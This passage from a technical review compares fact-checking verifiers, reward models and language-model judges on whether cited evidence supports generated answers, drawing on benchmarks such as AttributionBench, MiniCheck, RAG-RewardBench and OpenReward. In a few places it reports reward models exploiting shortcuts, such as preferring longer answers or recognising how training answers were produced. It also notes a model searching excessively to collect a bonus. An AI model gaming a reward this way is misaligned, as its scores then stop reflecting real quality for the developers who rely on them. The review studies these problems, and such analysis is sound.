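| Flan-T5 3B, fine-tuned | 55.7 | 75.2 | 44.4 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 43.2 | 55.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 55.6 | 85.1 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning raised Vicuna's accuracy on Bing's answers by 31 points, without any training on real search answers. With 242 examples, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the improvement is real. Some of it probably came from Vicuna learning what the task was, since it started only 8 points above random guessing and prompted models were very sensitive to wording. For example, ChatGPT's accuracy on the Bing answers rose from 45.1% to 61.7% when the researchers presented the task as an entailment question instead of using their own instructions.

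Results on the simulated test predicted results on the real one poorly. RoBERTa was almost the best model on simulated answers but the worst of the fine-tuned models here on Bing's answers, while Flan-T5 3B showed the reverse. A developer who compared reward models only on held-out converted examples could easily choose the wrong one.

Yue and colleagues also fine-tuned models on each type of data separately. Fact-checking examples and examples simulated from ordinary question-answering data helped most, and combining types generally helped further, especially on Bing's answers. This is the most direct evidence for GopherCite's choice, since fact-checking claims were more useful than the same number of entailment pairs for judging generated answers. But the question-answering examples also did well, and the fact-checking data included VitaminC with its edited evidence, so the benefit can't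 be credited to FEVER alone.

On Bing's answers, contradictions were the hardest category for every model in the table. Even GPT-4 labelled them as supported more often than anything else. The test must contain few contradictions, because the overall accuracies could not be so high if they were common, so the F1 scores for contradictions are imprecise. The printed annotation guidelines swap the definitions of the two kinds of error. This probably did little harm, because the examples below the definitions are correct and the researchers did the labelling themselves.

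GPT-4 misjudged about 36 of the Bing answers. Roughly 11 of the errors involved missed details such as dates and amounts. For example, according to one answer, people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, but the source mostly described a doctor's claims for tomatoes and for pills based on them. Another eight errors came from misunderstanding the labels, and five from comparisons, such as checking whether two numbers were equal. In the rest, GPT-4 overlooked the context and may have relied on information from its training. ChatGPT made this last kind of error far more often, in 79% of the cases it misjudged. GPT-4's lead may be slightly inflated because New Bing ran on GPT-4.

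### Little gain for a model that already knows the task

AttrScore's success with Vicuna was not repeated with a stronger starting model. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven sets of generated statements that people had labelled, reduced the labels to supported or not supported, and balanced them. It used 13,322 examples from four of the sets for training. For testing, it used 1,610 other examples from those four sets and 1,686 from the remaining three, which include a selection of the Bing answers.

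The table gives the average F1 for the two labels, where guessing would score about 50. Each cell shows the result on the four training sources, then on the three others. The TRUE verifier is an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on a mixture of entailment and fact-checking data, including FEVER and VitaminC.

| Model | Before training on AttributionBench | After |
|---|---|---|
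| Flan-T5 3B | 71.2 / 80.4 | 76.5 / – |
| Flan-T5 3B with AttrScore training | 68.1 / 74.6 | 77.7 / 84.2 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 67.4 / 71.6 | 78.5 / 81.1 |
| TRUE verifier, 11B | 72.2 / 80.5 | 77.2 / 83.4 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 73.3 / 78.9 | – |

Training on AttrScore's data made Flan-T5 3B worse on both tests. Its score on the Bing answers, for which Yue and colleagues had developed the method, fell from 82.0 to 76.3. Flan-T5's instruction training had included entailment tasks, so it could already compare a statement with a text. Much of what Vicuna gained from AttrScore's data may have been this general skill.

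The extra training also made Flan-T5 3B accept more unsupported answers on all seven sets. On HAGRID, the largest set, the share of unsupported answers it accepted rose from 34% to 54%, while the share of supported answers it rejected fell only from 8% to 5%. This looks like the bias toward accepting answers that can result from training on too many supported claims.

This bias does less harm to a reward model than to a verifier. If a model raises every answer's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so reranking still picks the same answer. However, with a fixed threshold for accepting answers, like GopherCite's rule for replying "I don't know", the higher scores could cause some answers to be wrongly accepted. Since AttributionBench measures decisions at one threshold, its results may overstate how much AttrScore's training would harm a reward model.

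Training on real labelled answers helped more consistently. Training on AttributionBench raised scores by an average of 9.0 points on the four sources used for training and by a reported 4.6 points on the others. After this training, AttrScore's version of Flan-T5 3B scored 1.2 points higher than the plain version on the four training sources, a difference that could easily be chance. For the other sources, the published table repeats plain Flan-T5 3B's scores from before the training where its scores from after it should be, so the best test of transfer is missing.

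Li and colleagues conclude that training on entailment-related data helps, but their results support this only weakly. After the same final training, the TRUE verifier scored 1.3 points lower than Flan-T5 11B on the training sources and 2.3 points higher on the other sources. Without HAGRID, it would have scored lower on the other sources too. A developer who already has thousands of labelled answers, as GopherCite's team did, should probably expect little benefit from adding general verification data.

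Giving GPT-3.5 the question as well as the statement and evidence didn't help either. It sometimes rejected a supported statement because the statement didn't answer the question. A reward model needs the question too, since it also judges whether an answer is plausible. It could make the same mistake, particularly if its training label combines plausibility and support, as GopherCite's did.

### Where people accept and verifiers refuse

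Verifiers' judgments differ from people's partly because people know things the evidence leaves out. In *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 people with training and work experience across 32 fields judged systems' answers to questions from their own work. The experts rated whether the cited evidence completely supported each sentence, and the researchers compared these ratings with the TRUE verifier's.

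When the verifier accepted a sentence, the experts agreed 88% of the time. But it accepted only 38% of the sentences that the experts considered fully supported. In one case, an answer recommended adding baking soda or calcium carbonate to raise the pH of water. The evidence stated that pool custodians add acids or alkalis, and gave baking soda but not calcium carbonate as an example. An expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and marked the answer as supported. The verifier rejected the answer because the evidence did not state this.

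Whether the expert or the verifier is right depends on who will read the answer, because every reader uses some prior knowledge to interpret the evidence. A reader who had never heard of calcium carbonate would have to look it up. GopherCite's crowdworkers would probably have used less knowledge of chemistry than Malaviya's experts, but more common sense than a model trained on FEVER.

Fine-tuning on the experts' ratings raised the share of supported sentences that the verifier accepted from 38% to 91%, while precision fell only from 88% to 82%. The combined F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.86, but most of the sentences were supported, so even a verifier that accepts too much can get a high F1. In medicine, one of the worst-supported fields, about 35% of the sentences lacked full support, and a verifier that accepted every sentence there would have an F1 of 0.79.

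AttributionBench's balanced selection from EXPERTQA gives a better idea of how much the TRUE verifier learned from further training. Before this training, it accepted 45% of the supported sentences and 36% of the unsupported ones. Afterwards, it accepted 77% and 60%. The training mainly made it accept more sentences, whether or not they were supported, so the share it judged correctly rose only from 55% to 59%.

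The experts' ratings may depend on information that the verifier doesn't have. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and found that about 27% involved such a mismatch. Annotators often saw the whole web page and the preceding sentences of the answer, while the model saw only an extract. Another 66% were failures to notice or connect details. In one case, GPT-3.5 read that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime" and accepted the claim that he had become a traitor.

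Some apparent mismatches are failures of inference. For example, Li and colleagues consider one extract insufficient to show that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", and 24 years before 2026 is 2002. A reader also needs to recognise that these are the World Cup finals, which a football fan would do without noticing.

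GopherCite showed raters and the reward model the same quotation, which avoided one source of disagreement but not differences in background knowledge. Adding FEVER claims might even have widened those differences, because FEVER's annotators had to judge claims on the evidence alone. A reward model trained on such labels could become stricter than the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict. AttrScore's mixture had the opposite effect, so the direction depends on the data.

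### Training data made for the task

If converted fact-checking claims are only moderately useful, better material might come from other tasks or from examples written for the purpose. *TRUE* (2022) provides an early baseline. It collects 11 datasets of human-labelled summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. It compares methods by ROC AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one. This measure suits reward models well because it depends only on the order of the scores.

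An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on ANLI, a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool existing models, averaged 81.5% outside the fact-checking sets, compared with 63.8% for word overlap. On one set of dialogue replies, however, word overlap scored higher than the ANLI model, 86.4% to 82.6%, because the supported replies mostly reused the source's wording. A test made of such replies would give little reason to collect verification data.

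Combining the ANLI model with two other methods raised the average to 86.0%, evidently because the methods made different errors. One of the added methods generates questions from a text and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The researchers examined 80 examples that all three methods got wrong and found that 35 had faulty human labels.

The TRUE verifier in Li's and Malaviya's experiments came later and was trained on the larger mixture with FEVER and VitaminC instead of ANLI. *MiniCheck* (2024) compares it with several alternatives on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets whose statements come mostly from language models. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50. ClaimVerify contains answers from AI search engines. LFQA is the closest to GopherCite's open-ended task because it contains long answers to ELI5 questions.

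| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples | Average of ten sets | ClaimVerify | EXPERTQA | LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE verifier | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Flan-T5-large trained on ANLI | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4 | 58.3 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | 69.6 | 58.3 | 84.5 |
| AlignScore with MiniCheck's synthetic data | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7 | 77.4 | 57.4 | 84.4 |
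| MiniCheck, based on Flan-T5-large | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 59.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | – | 75.3 | 67.6 | 59.2 | 83.1 |

The TRUE verifier did no better than a model with a fourteenth of its parameters and a tenth of its training data. AlignScore, trained on a broader mix that included question answering as well as fact-checking and entailment, scored far higher than both on LFQA. This fits Yue's finding that examples made from question-answering data are especially useful. Training may not explain the whole gap, though. The TRUE verifier scored 80.4 on LFQA in AttributionBench, so how researchers select and present the evidence seems to affect the result a great deal.

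MiniCheck's advantage comes from synthetic examples that require a model to check every part of a statement. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that establish it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all of these sentences and so supports the claim. A second version, written without one of the sentences, usually fails to support one fact and therefore the whole claim.

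The method also recombines the facts into shorter claims and labels each claim against every version of the document. A claim can thus be supported by one version and unsupported by another that differs in a single detail. Schuster and colleagues had used edited Wikipedia sentences in VitaminC for much the same purpose. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time, so that the training evidence isn't all in GPT-4's style.

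The clearest comparison is between two versions of Flan-T5-large. It averaged 61.4 when trained on all of ANLI and 74.7 when trained on 21,000 difficult ANLI examples plus 14,000 synthetic ones, with less than a quarter as much data. Using more of ANLI didn't help. Adding the synthetic examples to AlignScore's training raised its average by only 2.3 points, although its score on ClaimVerify rose by 7.8. No verifier or prompted model scored above 60 on EXPERTQA, which is further reason to think that the dataset's labels depend on knowledge outside the evidence.

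The choice of training data matters less for larger models. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) tested T5 models of three sizes on TRUE's 11 datasets. Training on synthetic entailment data instead of MNLI improved results by 8.6% for the smallest model, 6.9% for the middle one and 3.0% for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. GopherCite's 7-billion-parameter reward model is towards the upper end of this size range, so converted claims probably helped it less than the results from small verifiers suggest.

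### Whether prompting is enough

Developers may still need verification data, even though GPT-4 scored 85.1% on Bing's answers without any training for the task. The other tests were much less favorable to it. On AttributionBench, GPT-4 trailed every fine-tuned model in the table above, and on LLM-AggreFact it was level with MiniCheck.

Prompted language models seem better than entailment models at using context. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, removed a citation from a generated explanation and asked people to pick out the sentences that should carry it. They gave the same task to language models and to two entailment models, one of them the TRUE verifier. The language models' choices were closer to people's. The entailment models assessed each sentence separately, which is a disadvantage when a sentence depends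 on the one before it.

With newer models, the comparison is about even. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to check claims by searching the web. They first trained it to imitate 4,361 successful searches, then used reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The table shows its average accuracy on test claims from those datasets and on three other datasets.

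| Model | Datasets used in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| OpenFC | 84.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4 without search | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 73.8 | 56.1 |

Training improved Qwen3-8B by 25 points on the familiar datasets and by 14 on the unfamiliar ones, so training on fact-checking data transfers to new claims. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by 10 points on the familiar datasets but only matched it on the unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.4 may have had an unfair advantage because it used its provider's own search tool. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites for OpenFC but don't report doing so for that tool. However, GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one might well do better than the trained model on unfamiliar claims.

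OpenFC's result also applies only indirectly to GopherCite's problem. The claims OpenFC checks come from datasets, not from a system's answers, and it gathers its own evidence instead of judging a quotation it is given.

Cost is a stronger argument than accuracy for training a verifier. In 2024, checking LLM-AggreFact's 13,000 test examples cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. At those rates, scoring 64 candidate answers to one question would cost about 53 cents with GPT-4 and a tenth of a cent with MiniCheck. Scoring a million answers, as a developer might when using a verifier's output as a reward, would cost about $8,200 with GPT-4 and $18 with MiniCheck. Models as capable as GPT-4 have since become much cheaper, which narrows the gap, but the strongest current models are still expensive to call this often.

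Breaking each statement into separate facts before checking it is a common way to make prompted models more careful, but it multiplies the cost by two to four. *MiniCheck* reports that this raised GPT-4's average score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4.

Developers can use both approaches. GPT-4 wrote MiniCheck's synthetic documents, and GPT-5.1 corrected the searches that OpenFC was trained to imitate. Strong models have made it easier to produce training examples that fit the task. This weakens the case for borrowing claims from FEVER more than the case for training a verifier. In 2022, GopherCite's team had no model as capable as GPT-4 to write such examples, so converting an existing dataset was a sensible choice.

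### Failures that fact-checking labels miss

Real cited answers have faults that FEVER's three labels don't describe. The experts in EXPERTQA found that systems that searched before answering gave no citation for 18% of the claims that needed one. About half of the citations for medical claims led to sources that the experts did not rate as reliable. These were 2023 systems, and current ones may well do better. Fact-checking data such as FEVER would not have taught a reward model to notice missing citations or unreliable sources, because FEVER supplies evidence for every supported or refuted claim and takes all of it from Wikipedia.

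Partial support is a more common difficulty for explanations. When asked who plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, a system might answer Heath Ledger and cite a page that lists him only as one of the film's stars. The page shows that he is in the film but not which role he plays. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test with a separate label for such cases. They deleted facts from a database of linked statements and had ChatGPT write up the rest as evidence. GPT-4 had the best F1 of the prompted models on this label, but only 0.46, or 0.52 with worked examples. Models mostly mistook partial support for full support.

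Prompted models overestimated the share of an answer's facts that the evidence supports, while trained models underestimated it. In 200 partly supported answers, human annotators judged 58% of the facts to be supported. The figure was 84% for GPT-4, 25% for AttrScore, and 18% to 19% for models that Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned on their own data.

Those fine-tuned models had scored above 0.92 overall on new examples from the same generator. On 215 human-labelled answers, a fine-tuned Vicuna 13B scored only 0.38, barely above AttrScore's 0.36. A little more training on examples from this human-labelled set raised its score to 0.52. From the large generated dataset, Vicuna had mostly learned to recognise how the examples were made, and GopherCite's templates carried a similar risk on a smaller scale.

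A verifier that checks one source at a time can reject an answer that draws on several. A sentence in one EXPERTQA answer listed two radiological signs of fetal death, each with its own citation. An expert accepted the sentence, but the TRUE verifier rated neither source as sufficient. Yue and colleagues would have had the same problem with Bing's answers, because they judged each citation separately. MiniCheck also assumes that one document can support the whole statement. In Hu's test, GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.69 with a single citation to 0.45 when the answer depended on a chain of facts from several, and AttrScore's fell from 0.56 to 0.41. FEVER provides some training in combining sentences, but GopherCite's format allowed only one quotation per answer.

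Fact-checking labels are vague about how closely numbers must match. Bing gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, while the page it cited gave $132,147. Yue and colleagues labelled this a contradiction, but GPT-4 accepted the figure as close enough. Many readers would agree with GPT-4, especially since the page was a running estimate that might have changed after Bing retrieved it. A reward model has to learn how much rounding people tolerate, which depends on the question, and fact-checking labels don't specify this.

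A model that reads only the quotation cannot detect cherry-picking, because an answer can quote one study accurately and leave out five that found the opposite. AVeriTeC, one of OpenFC's training sets, has a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but only 196 of its 3,068 training claims have that label. OpenFC can search for the missing studies. GopherCite's reward model received no evidence except a quotation chosen by the answering model, so training on more claims of the same kind could not have taught it to detect what the answering model had left out.

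## Reward models and language-model judges tested on evidential support

When people choose between two answers, they consider whether each is helpful, clear and complete, as well as whether evidence supports it. A verifier that labels almost every statement correctly can therefore still make a poor reward model.

### Several qualities in one score

Verifiers and reward models differ first in their training loss. As Liu and colleagues explain, a model that labels single answers gets a low loss by giving each answer's correct label a high probability. Suppose two answers to a question are both supported, and a verifier gives each a probability of 0.95. Its loss is 0.05 on each, but the equal scores don't rank one answer above the other. Used as a reward model, it would have a preference loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, even if one answer is a full explanation and the other a fragment.

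A different problem arises when the answers differ in support but other qualities outweigh that difference. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding twice the probability that it is supported, its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and its length in hundreds of words.

| | Short, supported answer | Long, unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of support | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.9 |
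| Length | 60 words | 250 words |
| Score | 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.9 | 0.4 + 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.8 |

The model correctly classifies whether each answer is supported, yet it gives the unsupported one a 71% chance of being preferred. Even with support probabilities of 1 and 0, the supported answer would score 3.1 and the unsupported one 3.4. With the original probabilities, the supported answer scores higher only if the weight on support rises from 2 to about 3.3.

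Converted fact-checking claims could raise the weight a reward model gives to evidential support. In GopherCite's type A comparisons, "Yes" and "No" are about equally long, so a model can't get them right by rewarding length. But these comparisons don't show how much helpfulness people would give up for better support, which only comparisons between realistic answers can show. A reward model trained on too many converted claims might favour supported but unhelpful answers.

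Developers could also keep the two judgments separate by discarding answers that a verifier rejects and ranking the rest by preference. Length could then never make up for a lack of support. However, the verifier's mistaken rejections would be final. The TRUE verifier, which was much stricter than the experts in EXPERTQA, would discard many good answers.

### Tests that pair answers with documents

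Two benchmarks test whether models choose the better answer when they can read the documents the answers are based on. They cover reward models that output scores and language-model judges, which read two answers and write which is better.

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,485 pairs of answers to questions from 18 datasets. The researchers retrieved documents with six search methods and had 24 language models write the answers. Four commercial models then scored each answer on qualities such as accuracy and correct citations. The researchers dropped questions on which the four models disagreed, and paired answers whose average scores differed by one to two points. On a sample of 300 pairs, the models' judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with a human annotator's.

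The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the better answer. Guessing would score 50. The overall figure also includes pairs about harmful content and privacy.

| Model | General helpfulness | Combining documents | Citations | Knowing when to abstain | Conflicting documents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 85.9 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
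| INF-ORM 70B | 80.5 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.2 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |

Skywork-Critic had the best overall score of the 45 models tested, but it scored 18 points lower on citation pairs than on general helpfulness. Across all the models, the gap averaged about 10 points. The citation pairs are the most relevant to GopherCite, since they include ELI5 questions and depend on whether each sentence cites the right source.

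The labels may be part of the problem. GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied them, but its choices matched them only 69% of the time when it compared the two answers directly. The other three models matched them 60% to 64% of the time. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, because an average of four judgments can be more reliable than any one of them. But they evidently depend on whether a model scores answers separately or compares them, and a gap of a few points between two reward models probably means little.

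Jin and colleagues also tested models trained to answer from retrieved documents, such as Self-RAG. They checked whether each model gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. On average, these models did only 0.6 points better than the models they were built from, so training them to write answers from evidence had barely improved their ability to rank such answers.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) addresses the trade-off between support and other qualities, such as when one answer is more relevant but less faithful to the documents. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, ranks the criteria in a fixed order. A judge should first check whether declining to answer was appropriate, then which answer is more faithful, then which is more complete, and finally which is more concise. Under this rule, the short, supported answer in the earlier example would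 win however long its rival was. A reward model that adds up qualities can follow the rule only if support outweighs all the other qualities combined.

The benchmark has 2,000 pairs, some based on existing human ratings and others on answers deliberately made worse using a language model. In one pair, both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves as the team with the first pick in the 2015 NBA draft. The longer answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the first pick in 2018, which the document does not establish, so the shorter answer should win. In some of the conciseness pairs, the worse answer is a good answer padded with quotations from the source, so a reward model that had learned to favour copied text would get these pairs wrong.

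OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 55.3%, and SFRJudge-70B, a model trained as a judge, scored 51.4%. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25% rather than 50%. If o1 had seen each pair in only one order, its accuracy would have been between 55% and 78%. The best result on RAG-RewardBench, which averages the two orders, was 78.3%.

These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do considerably better. A more lasting finding is that a model can be good at judging general preferences but poor at judging evidence. Some reward models that scored above 90% on general tests judged only two-thirds of the citation pairs correctly.

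Accuracy on these pairs seems to matter for reranking. Jin and colleagues had seven reward models choose the best of 32 answers to questions that require several documents. The models that were more accurate on the benchmark's multi-document pairs also tended to choose answers that contained more of the reference answer, with an average correlation of 0.80. However, seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and overlap with the reference answer reflects correctness rather than support.

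### Adding evidence to preference training

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested whether comparisons designed around evidence improve a reward model. They started with 905,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where votes show which answers people prefer. They then added five types of comparison, one after another:

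- relevance: an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question;
- grounding: an answer that ChatGPT wrote with search results beats one it wrote without them;
- truthfulness: an answer written with search results beats a copy whose facts a language model has corrupted;
- relevant evidence: an answer written from relevant passages beats one written from irrelevant passages;
- thoroughness: a combination of the two answers with the most votes beats answers with fewer votes.

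Like GopherCite's types A and B, the truthfulness comparisons have a losing answer that contradicts the evidence. But they use full-length answers to real questions, which are much closer to what a reward model has to score in practice.

Rosset and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model on each mixture for 16,000 steps, so the later mixtures got no extra training. In the table, each row adds one type of comparison to those above it. The first two results show how often the model agreed with people's preferences. The last two show how often it preferred ChatGPT's search-based answer to the one written without search, first without seeing the search results and then with them.

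| Training comparisons | WebGPT answers | Difficult research questions | Search results hidden | Search results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 51.1 | 38.3 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| + relevance | 55.7 | 34.2 | 77.7 | 53.9 |
| + grounding | 57.6 | 56.5 | 76.4 | 69.5 |
| + truthfulness | 55.4 | – | 71.3 | 22.8 |
| + relevant evidence | 58.6 | 65.9 | 55.1 | 73.7 |
| + thoroughness | 58.1 | 66.8 | 53.4 | 79.0 |

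On the difficult research questions, agreement with people rose from 34% to 66% when the three types of comparison about evidence were added, slightly above GPT-4's 65%. But 34% is well below chance. All the answers to these questions came from language models, while the first two training mixtures contained only human-written answers. The early models had probably learned to give lower scores to some stylistic feature of the better machine-written answers. Training on any machine-written answers might have corrected that, whether or not the comparisons concerned evidence.

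The WebGPT comparisons are a better test for GopherCite's purpose because nearly all of them concern referenced answers to ELI5 questions. On these comparisons, the three types about evidence raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 58.6%. With 17,622 pairs, that improvement is too large to be chance, but always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%.

The last two columns help show what the models learned. After training on the grounding comparisons, the model picked the search-based answer 76% of the time when it couldn't see the search results, and less often when it could. Without the results to check against, it must have recognised these answers by their style or content. Training on the truthfulness comparisons then made it reject most search-based answers when the results were shown. This may be because the corrupted copies were based on search-based answers, so the same features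 now appeared in rejected answers too.

The comparisons about relevant evidence showed the opposite pattern. The model did little better than guessing when the search results were hidden, but picked the search-based answer 74% of the time when they were shown. This is a good sign in a model meant to judge support, because it could tell the answers apart only by reading the evidence.

The effect did not carry over to a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all six types scored 74% with the search results hidden and 72% with them shown. GopherCite's reward model was the same size, so it could also have learned to recognise how its training answers were made.

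These experiments don't directly test verification data, because the comparisons came from votes and language models rather than labelled claims. Some of the automatic preferences were also doubtful. When Rosset and colleagues had human annotators check the grounding comparisons, the annotators preferred the search-based answer only 57% of the time, and ChatGPT could often answer well without searching.

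### A judge trained on a hundred rating tasks

GopherCite mixed converted claims with human comparisons. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) did something similar on a much larger scale. They gathered 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research and organised them into 102 tasks, such as choosing the more helpful reply, rating a summary or finding the buggy program. Twenty of the datasets concern factuality or attribution, including VitaminC, with its edited Wikipedia evidence, and the entailment set MNLI.

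The researchers rewrote every task as a written instruction and answer, so that one model could learn from both labels and comparisons. They fine-tuned the 24-billion-parameter PaLM-2 model on the collection and called the result FLAMe. They trained a second version, FLAMe-RM, for 50 more steps on four sets of comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety.

The table gives results on four tests. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two responses to requests about chat, reasoning and safety, without being given evidence. LLM-AggreFact is the collection of support judgments used to test MiniCheck, and one row shows its two sets of long answers separately. In the last test, the model picks which of two long answers people preferred.

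| Test | PaLM-2 before training | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| LLM-AggreFact, overall | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM-AggreFact, long answers | 71.7 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 77.3 |
| Preference between long answers | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |

Training on the collection raised the overall LLM-AggreFact score by 26 points but the score on long answers by only one. On claims from Wikipedia, the score rose from 29 to 78. A score of 29 on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, so the original model may have given nearly the same answer every time. If so, part of the gain came from learning what the task was.

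PaLM-2 had less room to improve on long answers because it started at 71.7. The test also used at most 512 of them, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. Still, GPT-4 scored 77.3 on the same sample, so further improvement was possible. A large training mixture that included verification data helped least with long answers, the kind that most concerned GopherCite's developers.

FLAMe also shows that judging preferences and judging support can improve separately. The 50 extra steps raised the RewardBench score by 1.8 points and left the LLM-AggreFact score essentially unchanged. Vu and colleagues report only weak correlations between RewardBench and their other tests across versions of the model. They had hoped to use those tests to tune the model for RewardBench, but had to use RewardBench itself.

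For that tuning, they took a partly trained FLAMe model and trained it further on each task separately, for 3,000 steps, recording the effect on five RewardBench categories. In each category, a task got 2 points for a clear and stable improvement, 1 for a slight one, 0 for no clear effect and −1 for a significant decline. Tasks that totaled at least 5 points got a much larger share of the next training mixture. A new model trained on this mixture scored 87.0 on RewardBench with about one twenty-fifth as much training data as FLAMe. Tuning on the test itself probably inflated the score a little.

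This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of verification data. The partly trained model had already learned from the whole mixture, so every measurement shows the effect of more training on a task, not of leaving it out. Vu and colleagues also don't report the rating each dataset received. RewardBench supplies no evidence, so a dataset could greatly improve judgments of support and still receive a rating of zero.

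A reward model can also raise its RewardBench score through shortcuts such as response length. The longer response is the right choice in 79% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 6.5% of the mathematics pairs. A dataset could therefore appear to improve the model just by teaching it to prefer long chat replies and short proofs.

### A reward model that looks for evidence

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to gather its own evidence. Given a question and two long answers, the model searches Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature as needed, then picks the better answer.

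The training data required no human labels. A language model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The researchers treated the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them more than 27,000 comparisons. They trained OpenReward by reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the right answer and a bonus for using a suitable search tool. The bonus applied only when the choice was right. When they removed that condition, the model searched excessively, because it could earn the bonus even when it chose the wrong answer.

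The table compares OpenReward with two other judges built on the same Qwen2.5 model. The new test pairs come from the same process as OpenReward's training data. PandaLM, like RewardBench, tests general preferences between responses.

| Model | Training examples | New test pairs | RewardBench | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 54.2 | 68.3 | 72.7 |
| RM-R1 with OpenReward's data, no search | 27,000 more | 68.0 | – | – |
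| RRM | 420,000 | 54.3 | 78.5 | 77.7 |
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 91.3 | 77.7 | 79.4 |

The two RM-R1 results nearly isolate the effect of training on evidence-based comparisons. This training raised accuracy by 14 points, even though the model could not search. OpenReward scored another 23 points higher, through some combination of searching and a different training method. But the retrained RM-R1 has no results on the other two benchmarks, so its improvement may be specific to pairs made in this way.

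Some stronger models did surprisingly badly on the new pairs. On medical questions without search, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the "better" answer only 33% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 36%. Guessing would score about 50%, so these models must have usually preferred the answers written without the document. Those answers may have misled the models by being fluent but inaccurate, or they may often have been better. The second explanation is plausible, because Rosset's annotators only slightly preferred answers written with sources.

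An example pair in the paper contains an obvious clue. One answer begins by noting that the information provided doesn't discuss the topic, then relies on the model's own knowledge. A reward model could learn to reject any answer that opens this way, without searching for anything. If clues like this are common, OpenReward's score of 91.3% partly measures how well it recognises the way an answer was produced.

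The results on the other two benchmarks are more convincing because their pairs came from elsewhere. OpenReward beat RM-R1 by 9 points on RewardBench and 7 on PandaLM, and roughly matched RRM with a fraction of the training data. What it learned transfers to general preferences, but neither benchmark tests whether quoted evidence supports an answer.

Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to train answering models. OpenReward chose the better and worse responses to a varied set of prompts, and they trained Qwen2.5 models on these choices with direct preference optimization. This method makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones and doesn't need a separate reward model during training. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

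| Training | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| Pairs chosen by RM-R1 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| Pairs chosen by OpenReward | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 |

OpenReward's choices led to better results than RM-R1's on two of the three tests and slightly worse results on trivia. The average advantage was less than one point, far smaller than the 37-point gap between the two reward models on the new pairs. The tests also measure only whether answers are correct, so they can't show whether a model trained this way gives answers that its evidence supports.

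## Reinforcement learning with rewards for supported answers

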